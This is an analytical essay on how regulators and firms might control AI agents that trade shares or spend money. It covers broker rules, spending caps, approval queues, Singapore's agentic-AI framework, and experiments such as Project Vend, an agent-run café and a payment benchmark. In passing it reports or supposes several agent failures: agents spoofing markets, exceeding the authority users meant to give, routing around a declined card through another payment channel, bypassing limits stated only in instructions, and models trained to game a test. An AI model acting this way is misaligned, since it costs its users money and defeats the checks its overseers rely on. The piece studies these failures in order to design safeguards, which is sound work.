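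With older algorithms, prosecutors could look for intent in the design. In 2015 Michael Coscia, a futures trader, became the first person convicted of spoofing in the US, after his programmer testified that Coscia had wanted software that used orders as decoys. Nobody designs an AI agent's tactics in this way, but its conversation with the customer can provide similar evidence. An instruction to "make it look as if someone is selling" would be damning. "Buy as cheaply as possible" would not be, though a customer who then noticed the agent spoofing and let it carry on might be reckless.

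Robinhood's test agreement made employees responsible for manipulative trading by the agent "regardless of whether you intended it". The Husch Blackwell lawyers read the terms for connected agents as suggesting that users are responsible even for criminal violations. A private contract can't make a customer criminally liable. It might require the customer to reimburse Robinhood for a fine, but a prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

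Rules based on the orders themselves are easier to apply to agents. FINRA prohibits brokers from engaging in or facilitating certain trading patterns, such as repeatedly placing orders on one side of the market, trading on the other side and then cancelling the first orders. EU and UK civil law covers orders likely to give misleading signals about supply, demand or price, and regulators needn't prove that the trader meant to mislead. Under rules like these, a regulator could penalise a broker that ignored the pattern, and wouldn't have to decide what the software intended. The broker is also well placed to spot it, because it sees the orders and cancellations of every agent on its platform.

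### Thirteen questions for the SEC

On 23 June 2026, a group of House Democrats sent 13 questions about trading agents to the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins. The letter, which the Office of Rep. Foster (2026) published, asked:

- whether the SEC had consulted brokers and AI companies, and whether it had formally approved any launch or given guidance on one
- which safeguards it requires or recommends, such as limits on funding and order size, trade approvals and logs
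- whether a customer's choice of an outside agent changes any of the broker's duties
- what developers are liable for, when they must register and whether they must act in users' best interests
- whether AI models can comply with securities law, and what rules govern developers' use of customers' data
- whether agents could move markets by trading alike, or act on invented, outdated or planted information
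- whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress

The lawmakers wanted answers by 31 July, but the SEC doesn't appear to have published any. They also urged the SEC to revisit a proposal it made in 2023 and withdrew in 2025, on conflicts of interest in the technology that brokers and advisers use with investors.

Their concern about agents trading alike is hard to address through any one broker's duty to its customer. Suppose 1% of Robinhood's 29 million customers run agents on the same few models, and each agent sells $2,000 of the same share after the same headline. The result is 290,000 orders worth $580 million, each unremarkable on its own. Price bands and trading halts could slow the fall in price, but no customer would have broken a rule, and a broker couldn't have seen the problem by looking at one account.

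The platforms have a good answer to some of the other criticism. Before brokers offered official connections, customers who wanted an agent to trade relied on what Robinhood calls "workarounds or unofficial APIs", which can mean giving software the password to an entire account. A separate account with limited funds is safer. If brokers had to audit every outside agent, they would probably accept only a few from large companies, and other customers would return to the workarounds or move to a rival. eToro, Public and Coinbase also let customers connect agents, according to Roberts. Orrick's *Democratic lawmakers press SEC on broker-dealer and AI developer responsibilities* (2026) noted that by July, customers of some platforms could use agents to trade options and cryptocurrencies as well as stocks.

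This is a good reason to let customers choose which agent to connect. It doesn't justify disclaiming responsibility for the built-in agent, because Robinhood has already vetted the options. It also isn't an argument against a default limit on order size, which Robinhood could enforce without knowing anything about the software that placed the order.

### FINRA, the CFTC and the FCA

FINRA has described the risks but added no rules. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, warns that agents may exceed the authority a user meant to give them and that their reasoning can be hard to audit. Ruppert lists "trade execution agents" among six types that brokers are exploring, and adds that FINRA's existing rules still apply when its member firms use generative AI. That plainly covers an agent that a broker builds into its app, but it is less clear whether it covers one that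 a customer connects.

The CFTC will face the same questions once agents trade futures, which Robinhood plans to allow. CFTC chairman Michael Selig wants a "grounded" approach to agentic finance and has asked the industry for its views, as Law360's *CFTC's Selig Vows 'Grounded' Oversight Of Agentic Finance* reported. In December 2024, CFTC staff reminded firms that existing requirements cover AI, but they didn't address how to prove intent.

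The UK has gone further in warning developers. On 24 November 2026, the FCA set out its expectations for regulated firms, technology providers and social media platforms in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). The FCA is mainly concerned with agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions, according to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026). Some of these products may need FCA authorisation at launch, and others may need it later as they develop. Regulated firms that use agents, and their senior managers, keep their existing obligations, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026).

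A week earlier, the lawyer David Rundle had complained in Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026) that the FCA's findings on good practice in AI did little to clarify what it expects. Developers at least know from the new statement that they may need authorisation, but they still have to work out when a chatbot becomes an unauthorised investment business.

Misjudging whether an agent's developer needs authorisation can cost more in the UK than in the US. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a customer can generally recover money paid under a contract with an unauthorised business, plus compensation for the resulting loss. The customer may also be able to undo a contract with an authorised firm if it resulted from an unauthorised business's advice or arrangements. In *Adams v Options UK Personal Pensions* (2021), the Court of Appeal applied that rule against a pension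 provider because of what an unauthorised intermediary had done. A court can still enforce the contract if that would be fair. But a UK broker that lets customers connect any agent could face a similar claim if the developer turned out to need authorisation, so it has good reason to find out who made an agent before allowing the connection.

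## Applying trading controls to general AI agents

When an AI agent buys shares, its order has to pass a broker's automatic checks before it can reach the exchange. When the same agent buys filters, no similar rule makes anyone check the order. The argument for extending the trading rules to ordinary commerce rests on four premises:

1. Agents can commit money faster than people can review what they are doing.
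2. Someone controls a gate, meaning a point that every commitment has to pass.
3. Whoever controls the gate can test each commitment against limits.
4. The losses that these tests prevent exceed what the tests cost.

All four hold fairly well for share trading. For other purchases, the premise about the gate is the hardest to defend.

### Speed and absence

The speed premise fits an agent stuck in a loop. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, catalogued 63 confirmed cases since 2023 in which AI agents overran their budgets. An agent that retries a failed step for a few cents each time can run up a bill of thousands of dollars for whoever deployed it before anyone notices. Khan went looking for such cases, so the catalogue shows that the problem recurs but not how common it is.

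But the 2 a.m. order for 4,000 filters was a single order, which a clerk could have checked in less than a minute if one had been awake. In a similar case, Andon Labs, a start-up that tests AI agents in real businesses, handed a Stockholm café to an agent called Mona in April 2026. Mona placed ten separate orders with one supplier in 48 hours and wasted $106 on delivery fees, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. A manager who looked at the orders once a day could have stopped about half of them.

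AI agents can commit money when nobody is watching, and having a person review every transaction would defeat the purpose of using an agent. If an agent places 200 small orders a day and a clerk needs two minutes to check each one, the checking takes 6 hours and 40 minutes. This is a good argument for automatic checks, but also for simply holding orders until someone is at work.

### Who controls the gate

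A broker can check everything its customer sends to an exchange, but a firm that needs filters has many possible suppliers and several ways to pay them. Various companies along the way could run checks, but each would miss something:

| Who runs the check | What it can check | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or card issuer | Amount, payee and total spending from its accounts | Quantities, contract terms and other banks' accounts |
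| Wallet | Purchases made through the wallet | Purchases paid for in any other way |
| Card network | Payments on its cards, even from different banks | Bank transfers and rival networks |
| Agent platform | The user's instruction and what its own agent does | The user's other agents |
| Employer | Every order sent through its purchasing system | Anything bought outside that system |

Banks, wallets and card networks can also check a purchase too late, because they see it only when payment is due. A broker checks an order before the customer is committed to anything. If the filter supplier gives 30 days' credit, the contract forms at 2 a.m. and the bank first learns of it a month later. If the bank then blocks the payment, the firm still owes the supplier $48,000.

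Each spending limit is weaker when an agent has several ways to pay. If a firm gives its agent a company card, a bank connection and two wallets, each with a daily limit of $10,000, the agent can spend $40,000 in a day without exceeding any limit. An agent that is trying to finish its task may also respond to a declined card by trying the bank connection, so a payment blocked by one provider can still go through another.

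In share trading, the broker can add up a customer's orders across several exchanges. The nearest equivalent for the filter order is the firm itself, because it decides which cards and accounts the agent gets. A consumer has no purchasing department, so the best candidate is the platform, which has records of both the instruction and the agent's actions. But a platform that earns fees from sellers has a reason to set generous limits, and it can't add up a user's spending across Muse and Dot.

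The simplest control is to give the agent a separate account with a fixed sum and no credit, much like the one Robinhood requires for connected trading agents. The other gates then matter much less, except for purchases on credit. Many users instead give agents wider access to their money. Speakers at the November banking conference warned that a shopping task could give an agent access to more of a bank account than the purchase requires, PYMNTS reported.

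Often nobody has built a gate at all. Besides the 63 incidents, Khan lists 28 cases in which the maintainers of agent software acknowledged that it lacked budget controls, and 14 in which users asked for controls that didn't exist.

Trading controls can be applied to an AI agent with a narrow task. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Every action goes through secure hardware that blocks anything outside the agent's permission. Payroll suits this method because the amount is predictable and all the money leaves by one route, neither of which is true of shopping.

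### The filter order under three checks

Suppose the firm does route everything through its own purchasing system. The system blocks any order above $10,000, any second order for the same product from the same supplier within 24 hours, and any order that would take the day's total above $10,000.

| What the agent orders | Order cap | Duplicate check | Daily cap | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
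| 4,000 filters at once | Blocks it | No effect | Blocks it | $0 |
| 400 filters, ten times in one night | No effect | Blocks all but the first | Blocks all but the first two | $4,800 |
| 400 filters from each of ten suppliers in one night | No effect | No effect | Blocks all but the first two | $9,600 |
| 400 filters every other day, ten times | No effect | No effect | No effect | $48,000 |
| 400 filters of the wrong type | No effect | No effect | No effect | $4,800 |

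The order cap deals with the original mistake, but it does not stop ten orders of $4,800. The duplicate check blocks every order after the first, unless the agent varies the supplier. In that case, the daily cap limits the day's spending to $9,600. The firm also needs a monthly cap to limit an agent that reorders every other day.

The system must count an order toward the daily cap when the agent sends it, as EU trading rules require. If the system waits for the supplier's confirmation, a fault that hides confirmations from the agent will also keep its orders from counting toward the cap, and the agent will keep ordering all night.

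The caps also allow smaller mistakes. An agent could order 833 filters, more than twice the right number, for $9,996. A $5,000 cap would block that order, but it would also block the correct one if the price rose by 5%.

A limit on money or quantity won't stop an agent from buying 400 filters that don't fit. Ruppert notes that general-purpose agents may lack the knowledge a specialised task requires, which can lead to this kind of mistake. The firm could list the part numbers that fit its machines and have the system reject all others. That works well for things the firm buys every month, but it's much less useful for the family that wants a holiday, since they use an agent because they haven't decided what to buy.

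### What agents get wrong when they spend

Experiments with real money give some idea of how many mistakes these checks would stop. The most recent, *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026), gave 12 AI models 80 tasks that involved buying financial data from simulated sellers. The agents paid in a cryptocurrency pegged to the dollar. Some sellers tried to cheat, for instance by charging twice for the same data or quoting more than their list price.

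Of the 960 attempts, 175 failed. The main cause was a duplicate payment in 55 of them and a price above the list price in another 55. Ten more failed because the agent accepted an expired quote or used a seller the client hadn't approved. Ordinary software could have caught these 120 failures, 69% of the total, by comparing each payment with past receipts, the price list and a list of approved sellers. The remaining 55 failures included 25 wrong final answers and 12 cases of bad or missing data, which payment limits would have missed.

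Blocking a bad payment doesn't always save money, however. In one task, a seller demanded a second payment of $0.001 for a company filing the agent had already bought. Claude Sonnet 5.5 paid and failed the task. Claude Opus 5.5 refused and bought the filing elsewhere for $0.010. Refusing is still the better policy, because a seller that succeeds in charging twice will do it again. But a check that only blocks the payment leaves the agent to find what it needs elsewhere.

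On the 26 tasks that tested agents against dishonest sellers, GPT-6 Astra passed all 26, while GPT-6 Luna, Robinhood's free option, passed two. Sonnet 5.5 passed every task that tested whether it could stay within a budget but only seven of the dishonest-seller tasks, so an agent that respects its spending limit can still be easy to cheat. The sums were tiny, each model tried each task once, and the company behind the benchmark sells access to the system that the agents used, but these limitations don't explain the large gap between Astra and Luna.

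Mona's café is a messier test, with real suppliers and staff. The agent began with a budget of just over $21,000 and had less than $5,000 left by May, though much of the money had gone on setting up, according to AP's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026). Its purchases included 6,000 napkins and 3,000 rubber gloves. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café makes fewer than ten sales on most days. At two napkins per sale, 6,000 would last at least 300 days. A cap on days of stock would therefore have blocked the napkin order, while a cap in dollars would probably have allowed it because napkins are cheap.

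Andon Labs blames the repeated orders on the limited amount of text that the model can process at once. When an old order drops out of that text, the agent can no longer take it into account. A running total kept by separate software would not have this problem, which is a strong reason to keep such checks outside the model.

Limits could not have prevented other mistakes at the café. Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove. Although a limit can stop a bad order, it can't place one that the agent forgot. Mona missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders, and on some days the baristas had no bread and took sandwiches off the menu.

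Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market the company ran in December 2025, in which agents traded the belongings of 69 employees. Each agent had $100 to spend, and together they made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without advance approval. One agent bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had. A check for duplicate purchases would have missed this because the agent hadn't bought the first snowboard.

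Anthropic also tested whether a better model got better deals. In parallel markets where no goods changed hands, some people's agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5 and others' ran on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus buyers paid $2.45 less on average for the same item, against a mean price of about $20. An Opus agent sold a broken bicycle for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bicycle for $38. All of these prices were within the limits, and a cap is not designed to stop an agent from losing 12% on each deal.

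Anthropic's earlier experiment put agents in charge of an office shop. In the first phase, the only limit on order size was an instruction not to order "excessively" more than the shop could hold, which was about 30 of each product (quoted by Willison in *Project Vend*). Staff persuaded the agent to sell tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. A block on sales below cost would have stopped this.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase in which the company gave the agent better records and made it check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The agent had no access to the payment system, so a person had to approve every purchase. The shop did better, and Anthropic counted the fixed procedures among the most effective changes.

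### Clauses that matter more than the price

A contract can be dangerous even if the first order is small. Suppose a supplier offers the 400 filters at $11 instead of $12 to customers who join its replacement plan. The agent accepts, and the order falls to $4,400, which passes all three checks. Under the plan, the supplier sends 400 filters every month for a year, and the plan renews for another year unless the firm cancels 90 days ahead. The first year costs $52,800, which is more than the mistaken order for 4,000 filters.

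The same method still works if the firm applies its cap to the whole commitment instead of the first payment. The system multiplies $4,400 by 12 and blocks the plan. The difference can be large for rent. Andon Labs, which also has an agent-run shop in San Francisco, agreed to pay $7,500 a month for three years for the premises, according to Accounting Today's *An AI agent takes over a store and orders too many candles*. People signed that lease, but if an agent with a monthly cap of $10,000 had signed it, every payment would have passed even though the lease committed the company to $270,000.

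Contracts that renew automatically are harder to control because the total commitment has no fixed limit. The firm could cap contract terms at 12 months and block any contract with automatic renewal.

An indemnity clause may contain no number to test. For example, the firm might promise to cover whatever the supplier has to pay if someone sues over a faulty filter, which could be nothing or $5 million. A hard block would let the agent accept only terms that match, word for word, text the firm's lawyer has already approved, and would send any other version to a person. The check is reliable because comparing two texts needs no judgement. But it would also stop many harmless purchases, since sellers often revise their terms.

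The firm could instead have a second AI model read the terms and flag risky clauses. IMDA prefers fixed rules for higher-risk actions but accepts that a model may work better when a risk is hard to define. The office shop shows why a second model's review isn't enough for an important contract. A customer proposed that the shop lock in a January price for onions, and the shopkeeping agent and its AI manager both approved a deal for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. A 1958 US law bans onion futures, but the plan went ahead until an employee pointed this out. The agent also offered someone $10 an hour to guard the fridge, which is below California's minimum wage. Anthropic noted that the two agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. A reviewer built on another company's model might have different blind spots.

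Spending limits also don't cover obligations an agent takes on when it sells something. Mona sold a customer 300 coffees in advance for $952, or about $3.17 each. That may have been a good deal, but the café would still owe the coffees if the price of beans doubled. Andon Labs also let the agent arrange the café's electricity and internet contracts, so agents are already accepting contracts whose cost depends on terms other than the price.

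### Every deal, large deals or a delay

People can catch what limits miss, but the firm has to decide which orders they should review. Reviewing all 200 daily orders would take a clerk most of the day. If five of them exceed $5,000, reviewing only those takes ten minutes. The correct filter order, at $4,800, would go straight through, and the order for 4,000 filters would wait for review. An agent can stay below the threshold by splitting a purchase, deliberately or not, so the firm also needs to send the day's total to a reviewer once it passes a set amount.

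With delayed commitment, the system holds an order for some hours and then sends it unless someone cancels. This takes less effort than approving each order, but it works only if someone checks the held orders. Staff who have seen 300 harmless orders go out may not check on the day the list includes an order for 4,000 filters. If the system instead cancels any order that nobody has approved, unchecked orders don't go out, but the firm may run out of filters. Holding orders can also make them miss deadlines, as happened with the café's bread.

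A sensible firm would combine these methods. Small, familiar orders could go out at once, medium ones could wait until mid-morning, and large or unusual ones could need approval. Waiting until mid-morning is impractical when prices change by the minute or a flight has one seat left.

All of this assumes that people check what they approve. Citigroup's trader, a professional handling $58 million, dismissed hundreds of warnings unread. Project Deal suggests that people can miss a bad deal even when they look. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave the Opus agents' deals an average of 4.05 and the Haiku agents' deals 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one market and Haiku in another, 11 preferred what Haiku, the weaker model, had done for them. The stakes were low, and participants were rating finished deals in a survey rather than deciding whether to approve a payment,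 but they didn't see the difference even with all the time they wanted.

By contrast, the owner of the duplicate snowboard would have rejected that purchase immediately, as would a barista asked about the eggs. People seem to be good at spotting mistakes that conflict with something they already know, but they often miss a poor price when they have nothing to compare it with. An approval request should therefore include the comparison. A tired manager is much more likely to question "4,000 filters, usual order 400" than "$48,000, approve?"

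A reviewer can also approve too readily. The office shop's AI manager turned down more than 100 requests to be lenient with customers but granted about eight times as many. It cut discounts by about 80%, then tripled refunds. Because the manager was software, the case is weak evidence about human managers, but it does show that adding an approver does not always add an effective check.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond, since a low rejection rate or a very fast response may mean that they are approving proposals without checking them. But a manager who rejects 1% of orders may be careless or may have an agent that rarely makes mistakes. The firm would learn more by adding a fake order for 4,000 filters to the queue once a month and seeing whether anyone stops it.

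### Singapore's framework

Singapore has gone further than most governments in describing controls for agents in general. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) announced its framework, which is guidance for organisations that deploy agents. Singapore launched the framework in January 2026 and revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies.

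Much of IMDA's guidance resembles the trading rules. It tells organisations to limit what an agent can access, test it before launch, introduce it gradually, log its actions and monitor it while it runs. IMDA wants limits built into the system wherever possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a limit that appears only in its instructions. The office shop's order limit and the filter firm's limit of 400 both appeared only in instructions.

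Another factor in the framework is whether the organisation can reverse an action. Entering into a contract or sale is its example of an action that may be hard to undo. It recommends human approval for irreversible actions, such as payments, and for unusual ones, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. By the same test, an order for ten times the normal quantity would need approval however little it cost, which would have stopped the order for 4,000 filters.

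One recommendation is that the system should refuse by default when the people who approve actions can't be reached. Under this rule, an agent that needed approval for anything unusual would have had to wait until morning to place the 2 a.m. order.

Dayos, an automation company whose methods the framework describes, sorts its internal IT requests by how much harm a mistake would do, whether staff could reverse the mistake and whether a person could realistically review the request. Its agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer. It proposes a fix for another 30% but needs an engineer's approval, and it doesn't touch the riskiest 10%. A purchasing department could do the same, with repeat orders in the first group and leases in the last. The framework gives no error rates for Dayos, so it's hard to tell whether the company put requests in the right groups.

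The SEC can penalise a broker that breaks Rule 15c3-5, but Singapore's framework carries no such penalty and leaves each organisation to divide responsibilities with its suppliers. That may be right for now, because there is little agreement about who controls the checks an agent must pass before it commits money or contracts, but it will mostly help firms that already wanted to be careful.

Chen and colleagues propose tying an agent's spending authority to its model's test performance and checking receipts and prices before each payment. Based on their results, a firm might trust GPT-6 Astra with $10,000 and GPT-6 Luna with $50. This is a good idea, but it is incomplete. The firm would have to lower the limit automatically whenever its provider switched to an untested model. A provider could also train a model to do well on the test without making it much better at buying filters.

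### Cost

An order cap would cost the filter firm almost nothing. If it wrongly stops two orders a month, and a manager paid $40 an hour takes ten minutes to release each one, the cap costs $160 a year. Even if the supplier would take back the surplus filters for a fee of $6,480, the cap would pay for itself by preventing one such mistake in 40 years.

Checking with a second AI model can be much more expensive. In one part of the benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 spent an average of $0.0068 on data per research question, while running the model cost $2.20. Even a check costing a hundredth of that $2.20 would cost about three times as much as the data. Tuutti reports that on many days, running Mona already costs at least as much as the café takes in. Comparing a payment with a list of receipts needs no AI, so simple checks are better for small payments.

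A runaway trading program can harm other investors, whereas the filter order harms only the firm and perhaps its supplier. The firm already has a strong reason to cap its agent, so requiring these checks by law would add little except paperwork.

Consumers are in a weaker position because they can't build a gate themselves and the platforms' terms leave them with most of the losses. The best case for regulation is therefore for requiring platforms to offer working limits, including a cap on total spending, and to let users choose the amounts. A user who spends $200 at a time could set a cap of $300. Platforms should also have to watch for the same fault occurring across their users, because each user can see only their own orders.

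### Concentration and false assurance

A duty to run checks could also strengthen the largest companies. Meta or Visa can afford to build, test and certify controls, while a start-up with three engineers may not be able to. Companies that decide which agents get access can also use that power against competitors. Some large US banks already stop outside agents from moving money on their own, and Amazon blocks Muse. Both may have good security reasons, but a store that sells its own products also benefits when rival shopping agents can't access it. Rules that let any bank or wallet enforce a limit set by the user would harm competition less than rules that license a few agents.

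The objection that controls create false assurance is more serious. Knight's chief executive certified controls that failed five months later. A small firm that sets a $10,000 cap may conclude that its agent is safe, stop reading the orders, and miss one for 400 filters that don't fit.

Caps and duplicate checks are least likely to catch the remaining mistakes of the agents that people have most reason to trust with money. Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra each failed only one of the benchmark's 80 payment tasks. They made no payment or budget errors, and these limits would not have prevented any of the three failures.

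The limits could still be useful, because 80 tasks are too few to show whether an agent will add a zero once in 10,000 orders. The firm should treat its cap as protection against a rare disaster and have a person read at least some of the ordinary orders. It should also test the cap. IMDA advises organisations to attempt forbidden actions before they launch an agent, and the filter firm could do this in five minutes by telling its agent to order 4,000 filters from a test account.
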